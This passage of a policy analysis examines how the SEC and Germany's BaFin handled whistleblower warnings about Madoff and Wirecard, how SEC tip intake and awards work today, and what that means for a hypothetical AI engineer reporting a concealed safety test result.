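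These figures suggested that Madoff was not doing what he claimed, but they did not show what he was doing instead. In his early submission, Markopolos admitted that he had "no hard evidence of fraud" and said Madoff might be exceptionally talented or might be earning real returns in some other way, such as front-running, in which a broker trades for his own benefit just before a customer's large order moves the price. By 2005 Markopolos had listed about 30 warning signs and considered a Ponzi scheme much more likely than front-running.

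### The check that nobody completed

Kotz's outside experts said the most important step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. Real trades would have left records at organisations Madoff did not control, such as the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds position records for US securities. In every inquiry, SEC staff came close to making this check.

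In 1992, examiners got Depository Trust Company (DTC) records from Madoff instead of from DTC. In the examination that followed the hedge fund manager's complaint, staff drafted a letter asking the NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, for trading data. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. During the New York examination, an assistant director wrote to a financial institution through which Madoff said he cleared trades. The institution replied that his account had no activity in the period in question. The assistant director did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

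The enforcement staff asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, and the NASD found none. Staff had twice received the answer one would expect if Madoff's trades were fictitious, but they did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to get records from the European firms Madoff claimed to trade with, but decided not to send it.

At the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme* (2010), Kotz agreed that a single letter or phone call would have exposed the fraud. Staff had worried about receiving too much data, but DTC and the NASD would have had very little to send because Madoff was not making the trades. Kotz's experts, who were slightly more cautious, thought that comparing trading volumes would have revealed a major warning sign and that further inquiry would probably have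 uncovered the scheme, or at least the fictitious trades. Madoff also ran a genuine brokerage, so examiners would have found some trades and had to compare the amounts.

An agency handling the AI engineer's report might find no outside record like DTC's to check, because her employer holds the test logs.

### Why staff missed the fraud

Both examination teams were relatively inexperienced and looked mainly for front-running. The hedge fund manager had not explicitly mentioned front-running, but the examiners had since received another tip that did. Posner's *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, a law firm's summary of OIG-509, notes that front-running was the examiners' area of expertise. Members of the Washington team said they had not seen the manager's complaint or all of its supporting documents. In New York, managers delayed the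 examination to wait for one examiner who supposedly understood options, without asking other offices for someone with that knowledge.

The enforcement investigation had similar problems. In testimony the SEC later published, the staff attorney said nobody had told her why she got the case, but that her superior knew she had time. She and her colleagues spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his hedge fund clients' disclosures to investors were adequate.

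Staff also relied too heavily on Madoff's own answers. When they caught him in contradictions, they accepted his explanations. He sat with junior examiners for hours and told them he was on the short list to be the next SEC chairman. When he resisted their requests, their supervisors gave them too little support. Kotz also blamed pressure to complete a certain number of examinations each year, which led a supervisor to move examiners to the next firm when they wanted to continue examining Madoff's.

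The Washington and New York examinations were open at the same time, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. The SEC had a database of examinations, but one team had not recorded its examination there, and the other team had not checked.

The SEC's Boston office took Markopolos's 2005 complaint seriously. Its head wrote directly to the head of the New York office, and Boston later checked that someone in New York had the case. Kotz thought Boston would probably have uncovered the fraud if it had kept the complaint. The New York enforcement staff asked Peter Lamore, an examiner who had already looked into Madoff, for his view. Lamore wrote in an email to colleagues that they had heard basically the same allegations before (*Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, 2005). He thought Markopolos was on "a fishing expedition" and wanted to make money. His colleague John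 Nee replied that there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does" but that a Ponzi scheme seemed unlikely. Someone who had not worked on the earlier examination might have been more willing to consider that it had missed something.

Markopolos's interest in a reward was a poor reason to doubt him. In 2001 he wrote that he deserved compensation if a reward existed, but in his 2005 memorandum, as quoted by Skinner (2008), he wrote that no reward was due for exposing a Ponzi scheme. Three days before Lamore's email, he reminded the staff that the SEC's bounty applied only to insider-trading cases, a category he thought might include front-running. If he had mainly wanted money, he would have argued for front-running, which he considered the less likely explanation.

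Kotz found no evidence that a bribe, a financial connection or interference by senior officials had influenced the inquiries. He reached the same conclusion about the relationship between Eric Swanson, an SEC assistant director, and Madoff's niece, whom Swanson later married. He did not blame laziness either, since many of the junior staff had worked hard. Lori Richards, the former head of the examinations office, pointed out that the office had few examiners for the number of firms it oversaw. Kotz accepted that resources played a part, but told senators that more people would not help if they failed to take the right steps.

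### Whether a deadline or a duty would have helped

Kotz's experts proposed that staff explain the delay to the head of examinations if they took more than 30 days to assess a complaint or more than 60 days to start an examination it merited. These limits would have saved several months in both the 2003 and 2004 cases, but the same teams would probably still have begun the same narrow examinations.

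A duty to investigate would have helped most in 2000 and 2001, when staff dismissed Markopolos's early submissions. It might also have forced someone to look into the reports from the anonymous informant and the concerned citizen. It would have made much less difference to the other complaints, because the SEC opened an inquiry after each of them and could have claimed that this met the duty.

More specific duties would have addressed more of the causes. The NRC's rule that staff must deal with every concern in an allegation would have required the examiners to consider more than front-running. A duty to interview the source would also have helped, because New York examiners never contacted the firm whose emails they had found, and the enforcement staff turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. The experts recommended interviewing the sources of credible complaints in depth and, in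 certain cases, requiring examiners to check a sample of trades with third parties. The examinations office accepted all 37 of their recommendations, and the SEC has since changed how it sorts tips.

Markopolos might also have corrected the staff if they had been required to give him reasons. In *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, an email he forwarded to Kotz in 2009, he had told another SEC official that the New York investigation had produced "no result that I am aware of". He also doubted that the branch chief there had the mathematical background to follow his analysis.

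A duty to investigate may even do harm if a poor investigation satisfies it. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which reassured some of them. One experienced hedge fund professional told Kotz that he had read Markopolos's complaint and felt certain Madoff was not running a Ponzi scheme, because the SEC would have caught it. Investors later sued the SEC over its failures and lost.

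### The limits of hindsight

Kotz reviewed the Madoff complaints already knowing about the fraud and did not compare them with similar complaints about other firms, so his findings cannot show how often such warning signs turn out to be harmless. Many of the private firms that distrusted Madoff suspected a different kind of wrongdoing from the one he committed. They could also decline to invest without proof, whereas the SEC needed evidence to bring a case. Markopolos could also have seemed eccentric to a busy official, because he offered to go undercover with a new identity and a disguise and said he feared for his family's safety. In *The Rat Without a Tail*, an actuary's analysis of Madoff's returns, Forray concedes that it is easy to see why some officials dismissed him.

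Kotz told the senators that the SEC received thousands of tips a year, though he didn't know the exact number. His office's later review of the examinations refers to hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals. Assessing 200,000 tips at one hour each would take 100 people a year of full-time work, before any examination began. The SEC could not have followed up every tip thoroughly, which makes its decision to dismiss Markopolos in 2000 easier to excuse. But the volume of tips does not excuse the unsent letters, because by then the SEC had already selected Madoff for examination and assigned staff to it.

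## How the SEC sorts tips today

Since the Madoff scandal, the SEC has put incoming tips, complaints and referrals (TCRs) into one database and given one office the job of sorting them. Tips and complaints mostly come from the public, while referrals come from other agencies and from bodies that regulate their own members. According to the SEC's *Tips, Complaints and Referrals Intake and Resolution (TCR) 3.0 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020), the database dates from March 2011. Most of the SEC's divisions and offices have staff who can search it, so an examiner about to inspect a firm can check whether other offices have received a warning about it. A redesign in 2020 let staff search attachments too, where a technical tipster is likely to put the main argument. The database still depends on staff to enter information promptly and accurately.

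The Office of Market Intelligence (OMI), part of the Enforcement Division, sorts tips, complaints and referrals (TCRs). A separate Office of the Whistleblower runs the award programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but it does not choose which tips to investigate. The SEC (2024) told Senator Charles Grassley that much of this office's work is assessing claims for awards. The office's staff also run a hotline and advise investigators on cases in which an employer has punished a whistleblower or tried to stop someone from reporting.

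### From the form to a decision

A tipster who uses the SEC's online form must name at least one person, company, website or social media account and describe the alleged wrongdoing. She can attach documents, and she must state whether she is filing under the whistleblower programme. To claim an award, she must file under the programme and declare under penalty of perjury that her information is true.

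OMI staff research the tip and record what they find. They can then close it or assign it to a regional office, a specialist unit or a group of investigators at headquarters. If the SEC is already investigating the matter, the tip goes to the staff on that case. If the tip needs other expertise, such as knowledge of company accounts, OMI generally sends it to another division. The office that receives the tip can open an investigation or an examination, or close the tip. For matters outside securities law, the SEC says only that it "may" refer the tip to another agency.

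According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), staff are more likely to pursue a tip that is specific, credible and timely, for example one that identifies the people involved, describes particular fraudulent transactions or points to non-public documents. The engineer with the missing test run could supply most of this. But if she wrote only that her employer had hidden a dangerous result, OMI could close her tip because it alleged no breach of securities law. She would do better to show that the company had told investors its tests revealed no serious danger.

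OMI has little time for each tip. In April 2024 it had 24 attorneys below the rank of supervisor, two of them on temporary assignment, along with three accountants, three market surveillance specialists and some support staff. Quinlivan quotes an SEC statement that at least two of its attorneys look at every tip. In the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, the SEC received a record 53,753 TCRs, nearly 19 percent more than the year before, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities*. If two of the 24 attorneys read each one, every attorney would have about 18 to read each working day, with less than half an hour for each. This estimate is rough because staffing may have changed and attorneys outside OMI may do some of the reading. Half an hour is plenty for a complaint about a late refund, but an attorney would struggle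 to test an argument like Markopolos's about options volumes that quickly.

### What the tipster hears

The SEC tells a whistleblower much more about her award claim than about what it did with her tip.

| Stage | Who decides | What the tipster learns |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Nobody; the system logs online tips automatically | An immediate acknowledgment and confirmation number online, but no acknowledgment letter for a paper form |
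| First review | OMI | Normally nothing, unless staff need more information |
| Investigation, examination or closure | The office that OMI chose | Normally nothing, unless staff want her help |
| Successful case with sanctions over $1 million | The Commission or a court | A notice on the SEC's website, after which she has 90 days to claim an award |
| Award | Enforcement staff make a preliminary determination; the Commission makes the final one | A preliminary determination, then a final order |

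The SEC generally does not comment on whether it has opened an investigation or how one is going. Its staff concede that this "can be frustrating" but say it protects the investigation and the privacy of the people involved. They also will not give status updates on pending award claims.

The Office of the Whistleblower typically returns calls to its hotline within three business days, and it returned more than 3,500 in fiscal 2023. Many callers want to know how to qualify for an award or what has happened to their complaint. A caller can speak to an SEC official within days and still not learn whether anyone is investigating her tip. Bloomberg Law's *Being a Whistleblower Is Hard Enough. SEC Policies Make It Harder* argues that this silence and investigations that often take years leave whistleblowers and their lawyers unable to make informed decisions. The engineer, for instance, would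 not know whether to wait for the SEC or take her evidence to another agency.

The SEC has a good reason to stay silent while an investigation is open. That reason seems weaker once staff have closed a tip without action, since there is then no investigation to protect. But if the SEC told people only when it had closed their tips, anyone who heard nothing could infer that it was still investigating, and a blanket rule of silence prevents this. The need to protect investigations does not explain why someone who mails a paper form gets no acknowledgment.

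### What two people did to the figures

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before, more than half of that year's total.

Their tips make it hard to see a large change in how many other people are reporting. The table shows the totals without their tips. It uses the rounded 2024 figure from the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* and that year's award figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

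| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All whistleblower tips | about 24,000 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| Tips from everyone else | roughly 10,000 | roughly 15,000 |
| Awards | over $255 million to 47 people | over $60 million to 48 people |
| People who received awards per 1,000 tips | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| The same, without the two people's tips | about 4.7 | about 3.2 |

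The total rose by about an eighth, but tips from everyone else rose by about half, so anyone who looked only at the total would greatly underestimate that growth.

The two people's tips also make an ordinary tipster's prospects look worse than they are. About one person received an award for every 560 tips in 2025. Without the pair's tips, the figure is about one for every 310, assuming neither of them received an award. Even the second figure is not a success rate, because people who receive awards usually sent their tips several years earlier. The SEC also counts joint whistleblowers separately, and counts a person twice if she receives awards in two orders.

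The same problem would affect any figure for the share of tips the SEC follows up. If it had pursued 1,500 of the 27,000 tips, none of them from the two people, the rate would be under 6 percent of all tips but 10 percent of everyone else's. The annual report does not give the number of tips OMI passed on to investigators. The SEC (2026) announced that in fiscal 2025 it had closed 1,095 matters after investigating possible violations, but not how many of them began with a tip.

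An estimate of OMI's workload, however, should include the two people's tips, because staff have to look at a tip before they can dismiss it, and one of the 12,000 might be right. The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. That power is aimed at people who claim awards, so it may do little to deter someone who sends thousands of tips and never asks for money.

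### Awards in place of a duty

No rule in the SEC's published procedures entitles a whistleblower to an investigation. The SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), which guides investigators, states that it does not bind the Commission and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Under the SEC's whistleblower programme, however, a whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects if her information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC presumes that she should get the full 30 percent if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and she did not take part in the wrongdoing, delay unreasonably or interfere with the company's own reporting system.

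Awards give whistleblowers a reason to keep helping after they file. The SEC can raise the award percentage for someone who explains complex transactions or identifies witnesses. In one case from fiscal 2025, a group of whistleblowers who met with staff many times shared about $12 million. Investigators used to working with whistleblowers may be less likely to repeat the mistake of the New York staff who turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence.

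The award does much less to make the SEC read a tip. The SEC pays awards from a fund that it fills with money from wrongdoers, so its enforcement staff pay nothing whether they use a tip or ignore it. According to the annual report, the SEC's reasons for refusing an award include that enforcement staff never received the claimant's information or did not use it. This makes sense for a reward, since the person did not contribute to the case, but it means the SEC can refuse to pay someone because it failed to read their tip.

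*SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers*, published by Whistleblower Network News, an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers, describes such a case. The claimant had filed the right form, but nobody reviewed the information, and the SEC refused an award. The claimant objected that staff had violated their own manual by not searching the database before and during the investigation. Even if they had, the manual's disclaimer makes it a poor basis for a legal claim.

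Between October 2020 and April 2024, the SEC issued 305 final orders granting whistleblower awards and 549 denying them. If the staff make a preliminary determination to deny an award, the whistleblower can ask them to reconsider, and if the Commission also refuses, she has 30 days to appeal to a federal court. The SEC offers no comparable procedure to someone whose tip it closed unread.

A whistleblower may not be paid even if the SEC uses the tip. One person in fiscal 2025 identified key witnesses and documents and saved investigators significant time, but received no payment because the SEC had collected no money by the date of the final order.

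Awards also work poorly for dangers that do not lead to large fines. Even the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53, $1 million, would fall just short of the SEC's threshold, and an award of 10 to 30 percent would be only $100,000 to $300,000. That might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk her career. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law would get no award, since there would be no fine to share.

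### Whose tips get attention

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used freedom of information requests to study the award programmes of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex* reports that he found tipsters with lawyers do significantly better than those without, and lawyers who bring many tips do better than those bringing their first. The University of Kansas School of Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022) describes why he thinks this happens. The SEC received nearly 50 tips each working day in 2021 and had only a few dozen people to sift them, so he thinks it effectively left the sorting to private lawyers, especially a small group of well-connected ones.

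These results could arise even if OMI staff never looked at the lawyer's name. A lawyer who receives a share of any award has good reason to reject weak cases, and an experienced one knows what evidence the SEC wants, so tips from repeat players might simply be stronger. But staff might also give a familiar lawyer's tip more time than an equally good one from a stranger. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare tips of similar quality or have staff assess them with the names removed.

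Whistleblower Network News' *FOIA Documents Discredit Articles Attacking SEC Whistleblower Program* disputes Platt's account and a similar one by Bloomberg Law. The outlet says its review of the same documents found strong evidence against their conclusions, and notes that Platt's article was a draft that had not been peer reviewed. The outlet has a stake in defending the programme, but it may still be right about the documents. Its objection answers the charge of favouritism better than it answers Platt's concern that part of a public agency's sorting is now done by private lawyers, who don't have to account to the public for the cases they reject.

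The rules on anonymity push whistleblowers towards lawyers who work for a share of the award. Someone who wants an award can hide her name from the SEC only if a lawyer files for her, and an AI engineer may well want both the award and anonymity. But a lawyer paid this way will look for a case likely to bring in more than $1 million, and may decline hers however serious the danger she reports.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

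In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the agreements OpenAI had its employees sign. According to their letter to the SEC's chair, these agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a non-disclosure clause, tell current and former employees that they were free to report to the SEC, and undo the agreements' deterrent effect. They also asked the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement.

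A complaint about OpenAI's secrecy went to the SEC because of the agency's Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections*, the rule is not limited to employers and their employees, and only the SEC can bring a case under it. OpenAI did not have to be listed on a stock exchange for the rule to apply. The SEC brought five such cases in fiscal 2023, one of which ended in a $10 million penalty, then the largest for a case based on this rule alone.

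The complaint also suited the SEC's staff because they could decide it mainly by reading contracts, which securities lawyers do well, without having to judge whether a model was dangerous.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements in the following year. The SEC generally does not reveal whether it has opened an investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint, investigated and found no breach, or was still investigating.

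Even a complete victory would have had a limited effect on AI safety. The SEC could have freed employees to report possible securities violations, but the rule would not have required the SEC to look into the dangers they described. If the engineer's contract forbade her to contact the SEC, the agency could fine her employer for that clause and still close her report about the missing test run because no investor had been misled.

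### Changes since 2025

The SEC has lost staff while the number of tips has grown. It had 4,213 full-time equivalent employees at the end of September 2025, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. GAO interviewed 61 employees about that year's workforce reductions, and 48 raised concerns about the effects. Thirty-three said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many people OMI lost.

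In November 2026 the SEC (2026) announced that it had hired attorneys, accountants, technologists and data specialists during the fiscal year. It had also set up a Retail Fraud Working Group, whose members review tips and complaints about schemes aimed at ordinary investors and look for patterns in data from several agencies. The group's work has led to more than a dozen new investigations. The group gives some tips a second chance of attention after OMI's review, mainly those about frauds on the public. It would be unlikely to take up an engineer's report that an AI company had misled its large investors.

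The Enforcement Division also revised its manual in February 2026, for the first time since 2017. One of the main changes standardises the Wells process, in which staff who intend to recommend charges tell the person or company and invite a response. This gives the accused a clearer procedure, but the manual still gives tipsters no right to one.

The SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2026, slightly fewer than the year before, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Whistleblower attorneys say in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) that AI is causing a surge of tips. The annual total does not show a surge, but one could have begun late in the year or been offset by fewer tips from the two prolific senders. If AI makes it easy to write long, plausible complaints, the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence (OMI)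 will find it harder to identify good tips by how specific they are.

The SEC's annual whistleblower awards have varied greatly, from nearly $600 million in 2023 to about $60 million in 2025. The agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but by the end of that year it had awarded more than $158 million to 65 people.

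Future awards may be smaller, because they depend on the cases the SEC brings now. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 in 2023, and the monetary relief it obtained fell sharply. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, says these numbers are not the only or best measure of its work, and fewer, well-chosen cases may protect investors better. But a whistleblower's award depends on whether the SEC uses her tip, and she has to report without knowing what its priorities will be when it decides.

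## BaFin and the warnings about Wirecard

SEC staff who doubted Markopolos's motives ignored much of what he told them. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, went further against critics of the payments company Wirecard by filing a criminal complaint that named two journalists. Wirecard was then in the DAX 30, Germany's leading share index. On 22 June 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trust accounts probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later, and some investors later sued BaFin.

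The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, to examine how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) covers January 2015 to August 2020 and gives dates for most of the warnings.

### Who warned BaFin and who warned the press

Wirecard processed card payments. It said it earned revenue through partner companies in countries where it had no licence. Internal documents obtained by the *Financial Times* (FT) indicated that three of these partners supplied 95 percent of its operating profit in 2016. FT reporters then made the kind of outside check that SEC staff never completed on Madoff. They looked for partners' offices in the Philippines and Dubai and found that they did not exist or were extremely small. They also checked the 34 clients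 listed for one partner, Al Alam. Fifteen said they had never heard of it, and eight others had stopped trading by the time the business supposedly took place.

Some of the warnings came from short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. They profit when bad news lowers the price.

| Date | Source | Who received the warning | What BaFin did |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2015 | FT blog series on the accounts | The public | Nothing at first; its accounting team learned of the articles in 2017 |
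| February and March 2016 | Zatarra, anonymous short sellers | The public, and BaFin soon after publication | Investigated traders; asked the accounting panel FREP to treat Wirecard as a higher risk |
| September 2016 | A whistleblower | FREP | Nothing; the tip went to FREP |
| February 2017 | *Manager Magazin* | The public | Asked FREP about the article; looked for manipulation by traders |
| 28 January 2019 | An anonymous whistleblower | BaFin | Evaluated the documents but did not pass them to FREP |
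| 30 January to 7 February 2019 | The FT | The public | Investigated short sellers, requested an accounting examination and restricted short selling |
| 29 March 2019 | The FT, on the partner companies | The public | Its accounting team missed the article until October |
| 3 April 2019 | A whistleblower who linked to that article | BaFin | Sent the complaint to other teams |
| October 2019 | The FT, on Al Alam's clients | The public | Asked FREP to widen its examination |

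BaFin's Raimund Röseler told the parliamentary inquiry that colleagues had analysed the Zatarra report, though he could not remember how BaFin obtained it (Deutscher Bundestag, *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/36*, 2021). In January 2020, Commerzbank also warned BaFin about money-laundering risks at Wirecard, according to an FT report based on unnamed sources and cited by Nair (2021).

Pav Gill, a Wirecard insider, warned the press. *What the SEC can learn from its German peer BaFin*, a blog post by the law firm Constantine Cannon, names him as a source for the FT. ESMA does not identify the person who wrote to BaFin in January 2019, and its timeline does not connect Gill with that report.

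The anonymous whistleblower gave BaFin a preliminary report by Rajah & Tann, a Singapore law firm investigating Wirecard's Asian subsidiaries. BaFin had the report two days before the FT revealed the investigation. Germany's finance ministry later confirmed that BaFin had received documents that month and evaluated them alongside the FT's reporting, according to Bloomberg News' *Wirecard whistleblower tipped off German regulator in early 2019* (2020).

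### Investigating the critics

A share price may fall after a critical article because investors believe the article, or because short sellers have spread false claims to profit from the fall. In 2016, 2017 and 2018, BaFin's market abuse team investigated whether short sellers had done this to Wirecard. It opened another investigation on 1 February 2019, two days after the FT's first article that year. On 18 February BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing net short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months. On 10 April it filed a criminal complaint against traders and two journalists on suspicion of market manipulation.

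BaFin did act on the allegations against the company. It asked FREP to examine the half-year accounts three days before the ban, sought help from Singapore's authorities over the suspected fictitious contracts, and inspected money-laundering controls at Wirecard's bank in July. But it left the examination of the accounts to FREP, a private body with weaker powers, while it investigated the critics itself.

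The market abuse team also required more evidence before investigating the company's accounts. It told ESMA that it acted on false financial statements only when an accounting examination had produced precise indications of misleading information. But it did not wait for an examination of Wirecard before investigating the people who said the accounts were false. Traders can break market abuse rules even when their information is true, so BaFin had legitimate reasons to investigate them. Still, it could not tell whether the articles had misled investors without finding out whether Wirecard's revenues were real.

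The ban influenced FREP's examination of Wirecard's accounts. FREP thought the ban might mean that BaFin had found no wrongdoing by Wirecard, an interpretation BaFin later called a misunderstanding. Wirecard had encouraged similar thinking in 2017, when it reminded FREP that the *Manager Magazin* article had appeared amid attacks by short sellers. ESMA had supported the ban, and its review focused on the supervision of accounts, so the review is not an independent assessment of whether the ban was justified.

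BaFin treated its suspicions about the critics as grounds for an investigation, which could discourage people with no financial interest from coming forward. Transparency International's *Wirecard scandal* says that BaFin acted vigorously against whistleblowers and journalists but failed to follow up inside information. ESMA's timeline supports the claim about journalists but does not show BaFin pursuing an insider who had reported to it.

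An AI company could respond to the engineer's report by accusing her of stealing the test logs or trying to help a competitor. Even if the accusation were true, the agency would need to compare the two runs to learn whether the company had withheld a dangerous result.

### How each body waited for the other

Until the reforms, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP) examined listed companies' accounts first and relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation. BaFin could request an examination if it had concrete indications of a breach. It could compel answers itself only at a second stage, for example if the company rejected FREP's findings or BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work.

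In September 2016, a whistleblower told FREP that some of the amounts Wirecard owed and was owed in its payments business looked questionable. FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts and added some of the allegations to that work. It questioned Wirecard and its auditor, EY, and obtained an interim report from an outside investigator Wirecard had hired. In December it closed the examination without finding an error.

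*Manager Magazin* published similar allegations two months later. BaFin asked whether FREP had considered them, and FREP requested more information from Wirecard. FREP noted in an internal paper that Wirecard had still not explained €250 million in receivables, but told BaFin there was no sufficiently concrete evidence of a breach. BaFin agreed, reasoning in a memo that accounts that failed to explain a business intelligibly broke the rules only if a legal standard required such an explanation.

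The 2019 examination moved slowly. FREP sent its first questions more than six weeks after BaFin's request, and one examiner did most of the work. After the FT's October article, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and FREP decided to wait for the result. KPMG reported six months later that it could not establish whether the revenues from partner companies existed.

Meanwhile, BaFin was waiting for FREP to examine Wirecard. It did not ask for a written progress report until May 2020, almost 15 months after requesting the examination. BaFin then concluded that it had no substantial doubts about FREP's work, but ESMA found that BaFin had too little information to judge that work thoroughly.

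The two bodies also disagreed about who should handle suspected fraud. FREP argued that BaFin could take over, since FREP could do little more than question the managers under suspicion. BaFin said that allegations of manipulation did not entitle it to take over and that FREP remained responsible. They had discussed this at a meeting in October 2015 but left with different understandings of what they had agreed.

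Even press monitoring depended on this division of work. BaFin said it was appropriate to rely on FREP's media committee, but that committee reviewed German publications. BaFin's own press office covered international media only in exceptional cases, so both bodies could easily miss the FT's articles.

### What ESMA and the Bundestag found

ESMA found that information did not move reliably between BaFin's teams. BaFin sent the complaint of 3 April 2019 to its teams for banking supervision, money laundering and company disclosures, because it thought the complaint mainly concerned inside information. Nobody sent the linked article to the accounting team. ESMA thought that team might otherwise have asked FREP to examine the partner companies months earlier.

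Confidentiality caused another delay. BaFin could pass a whistleblower's information to FREP, which was examining Wirecard's accounts, only with the whistleblower's consent. It applied this rule even to the anonymous sender of the Rajah & Tann report, so FREP did not get the report until mid-2019, when Wirecard provided it. ESMA recommended that BaFin and FREP share anonymised complaints immediately, since the recipient would be very unlikely to identify the source.

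ESMA also had doubts about BaFin's independence. BaFin sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, some of them before BaFin acted. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions, but it did not receive full records of their telephone calls. Some BaFin staff who worked on market abuse had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives, and BaFin did not keep an up-to-date record of employees' holdings in listed companies. In January 2021 BaFin reported an employee to prosecutors for suspected insider trading, according to DW's *German regulator reports insider trading among own ranks* (2021). The employee had allegedly sold products based on Wirecard's shares the day before the scandal broke.

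ESMA judged that both bodies had adequate resources, so a staff shortage does not explain the missed articles or the poor coordination. However, neither body could match KPMG's investigation, which reportedly had a budget of about €10 million and up to 40 people.

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, opened its own inquiry in October 2020 and published the final report in June 2021 (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). The Bundestag's published mandate for the inquiry included examining whether BaFin could or should have recognised criminal conduct earlier. BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* reports that lawmakers blamed "collective supervisory failures", a "German siege mentality with regard to foreigners" and the desire for a national technology champion.

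MarketBeat's *German finance minister, auditors faulted in Wirecard probe* (2021) reports accusations of numerous failings against the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, and EY. Scholz was running for chancellor that year, and opposition parties wanted to highlight his ministry's mistakes. Three of them, the FDP, Linke and Grüne, drafted a separate report, *Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021). A siege mentality would help explain why officials distrusted a foreign newspaper, but it is harder to prove than a complaint that never reached the accounting team. Landgraf objects in *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus* that the final report left important questions open and responsibilities unassigned.

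### BaFin's defence

Germany's finance ministry argued that BaFin supervised only Wirecard's bank because the parent company did not count as a financial holding company. BaFin and Germany's central bank had reached that view in 2017, before the collapse, and the European Central Bank later agreed. The authorities also disputed who should supervise the parent for money laundering, and they had still not settled this on the day it filed for insolvency.

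Although the argument explains why BaFin did not supervise the parent company like a bank, it does not excuse BaFin's handling of the accounts, because BaFin could request an examination of a listed company even if it was not a bank. It could also investigate misleading statements to investors, and did so in April 2020, after Wirecard claimed that KPMG had found nothing substantial.

BaFin's better argument was that press reports alone did not justify a criminal complaint against Wirecard, and that FREP had confirmed in writing in 2017 that it had considered the allegations. This was a reasonable basis for caution in 2017, though ESMA still thought BaFin should have requested an examination. The argument was less convincing after January 2019, when BaFin also had the law firm's preliminary report. BaFin told prosecutors about the FT's articles that year, but it did not file a criminal complaint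 against Wirecard until 2 June 2020, almost 14 months after its complaint naming journalists.

BaFin also said it lacked the powers for a forensic investigation and that ESMA was judging it with hindsight. ESMA partly agreed. It recommended wider powers to get information from third parties but acknowledged that BaFin might still not have had enough information to report accounting fraud before June 2020. But BaFin could have circulated the April 2019 complaint to its accounting staff without any new powers.

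### The reforms and BaFin's whistleblower office

The Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021 abolished the two-stage system. Since January 2022, BaFin alone has examined listed companies' accounts, with wider powers to demand information from third parties and search premises. It no longer has to wait for a private panel or get a whistleblower's consent to share her evidence with it. The law also restricted trading by BaFin's employees.

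BaFin also restructured its contact point for whistleblowers. BaFin says its online system, like the EU AI Office's tool, lets whistleblowers upload documents and answer questions anonymously. Since 2023, Germany's whistleblower act has required BaFin to check reports that fall within its scope.

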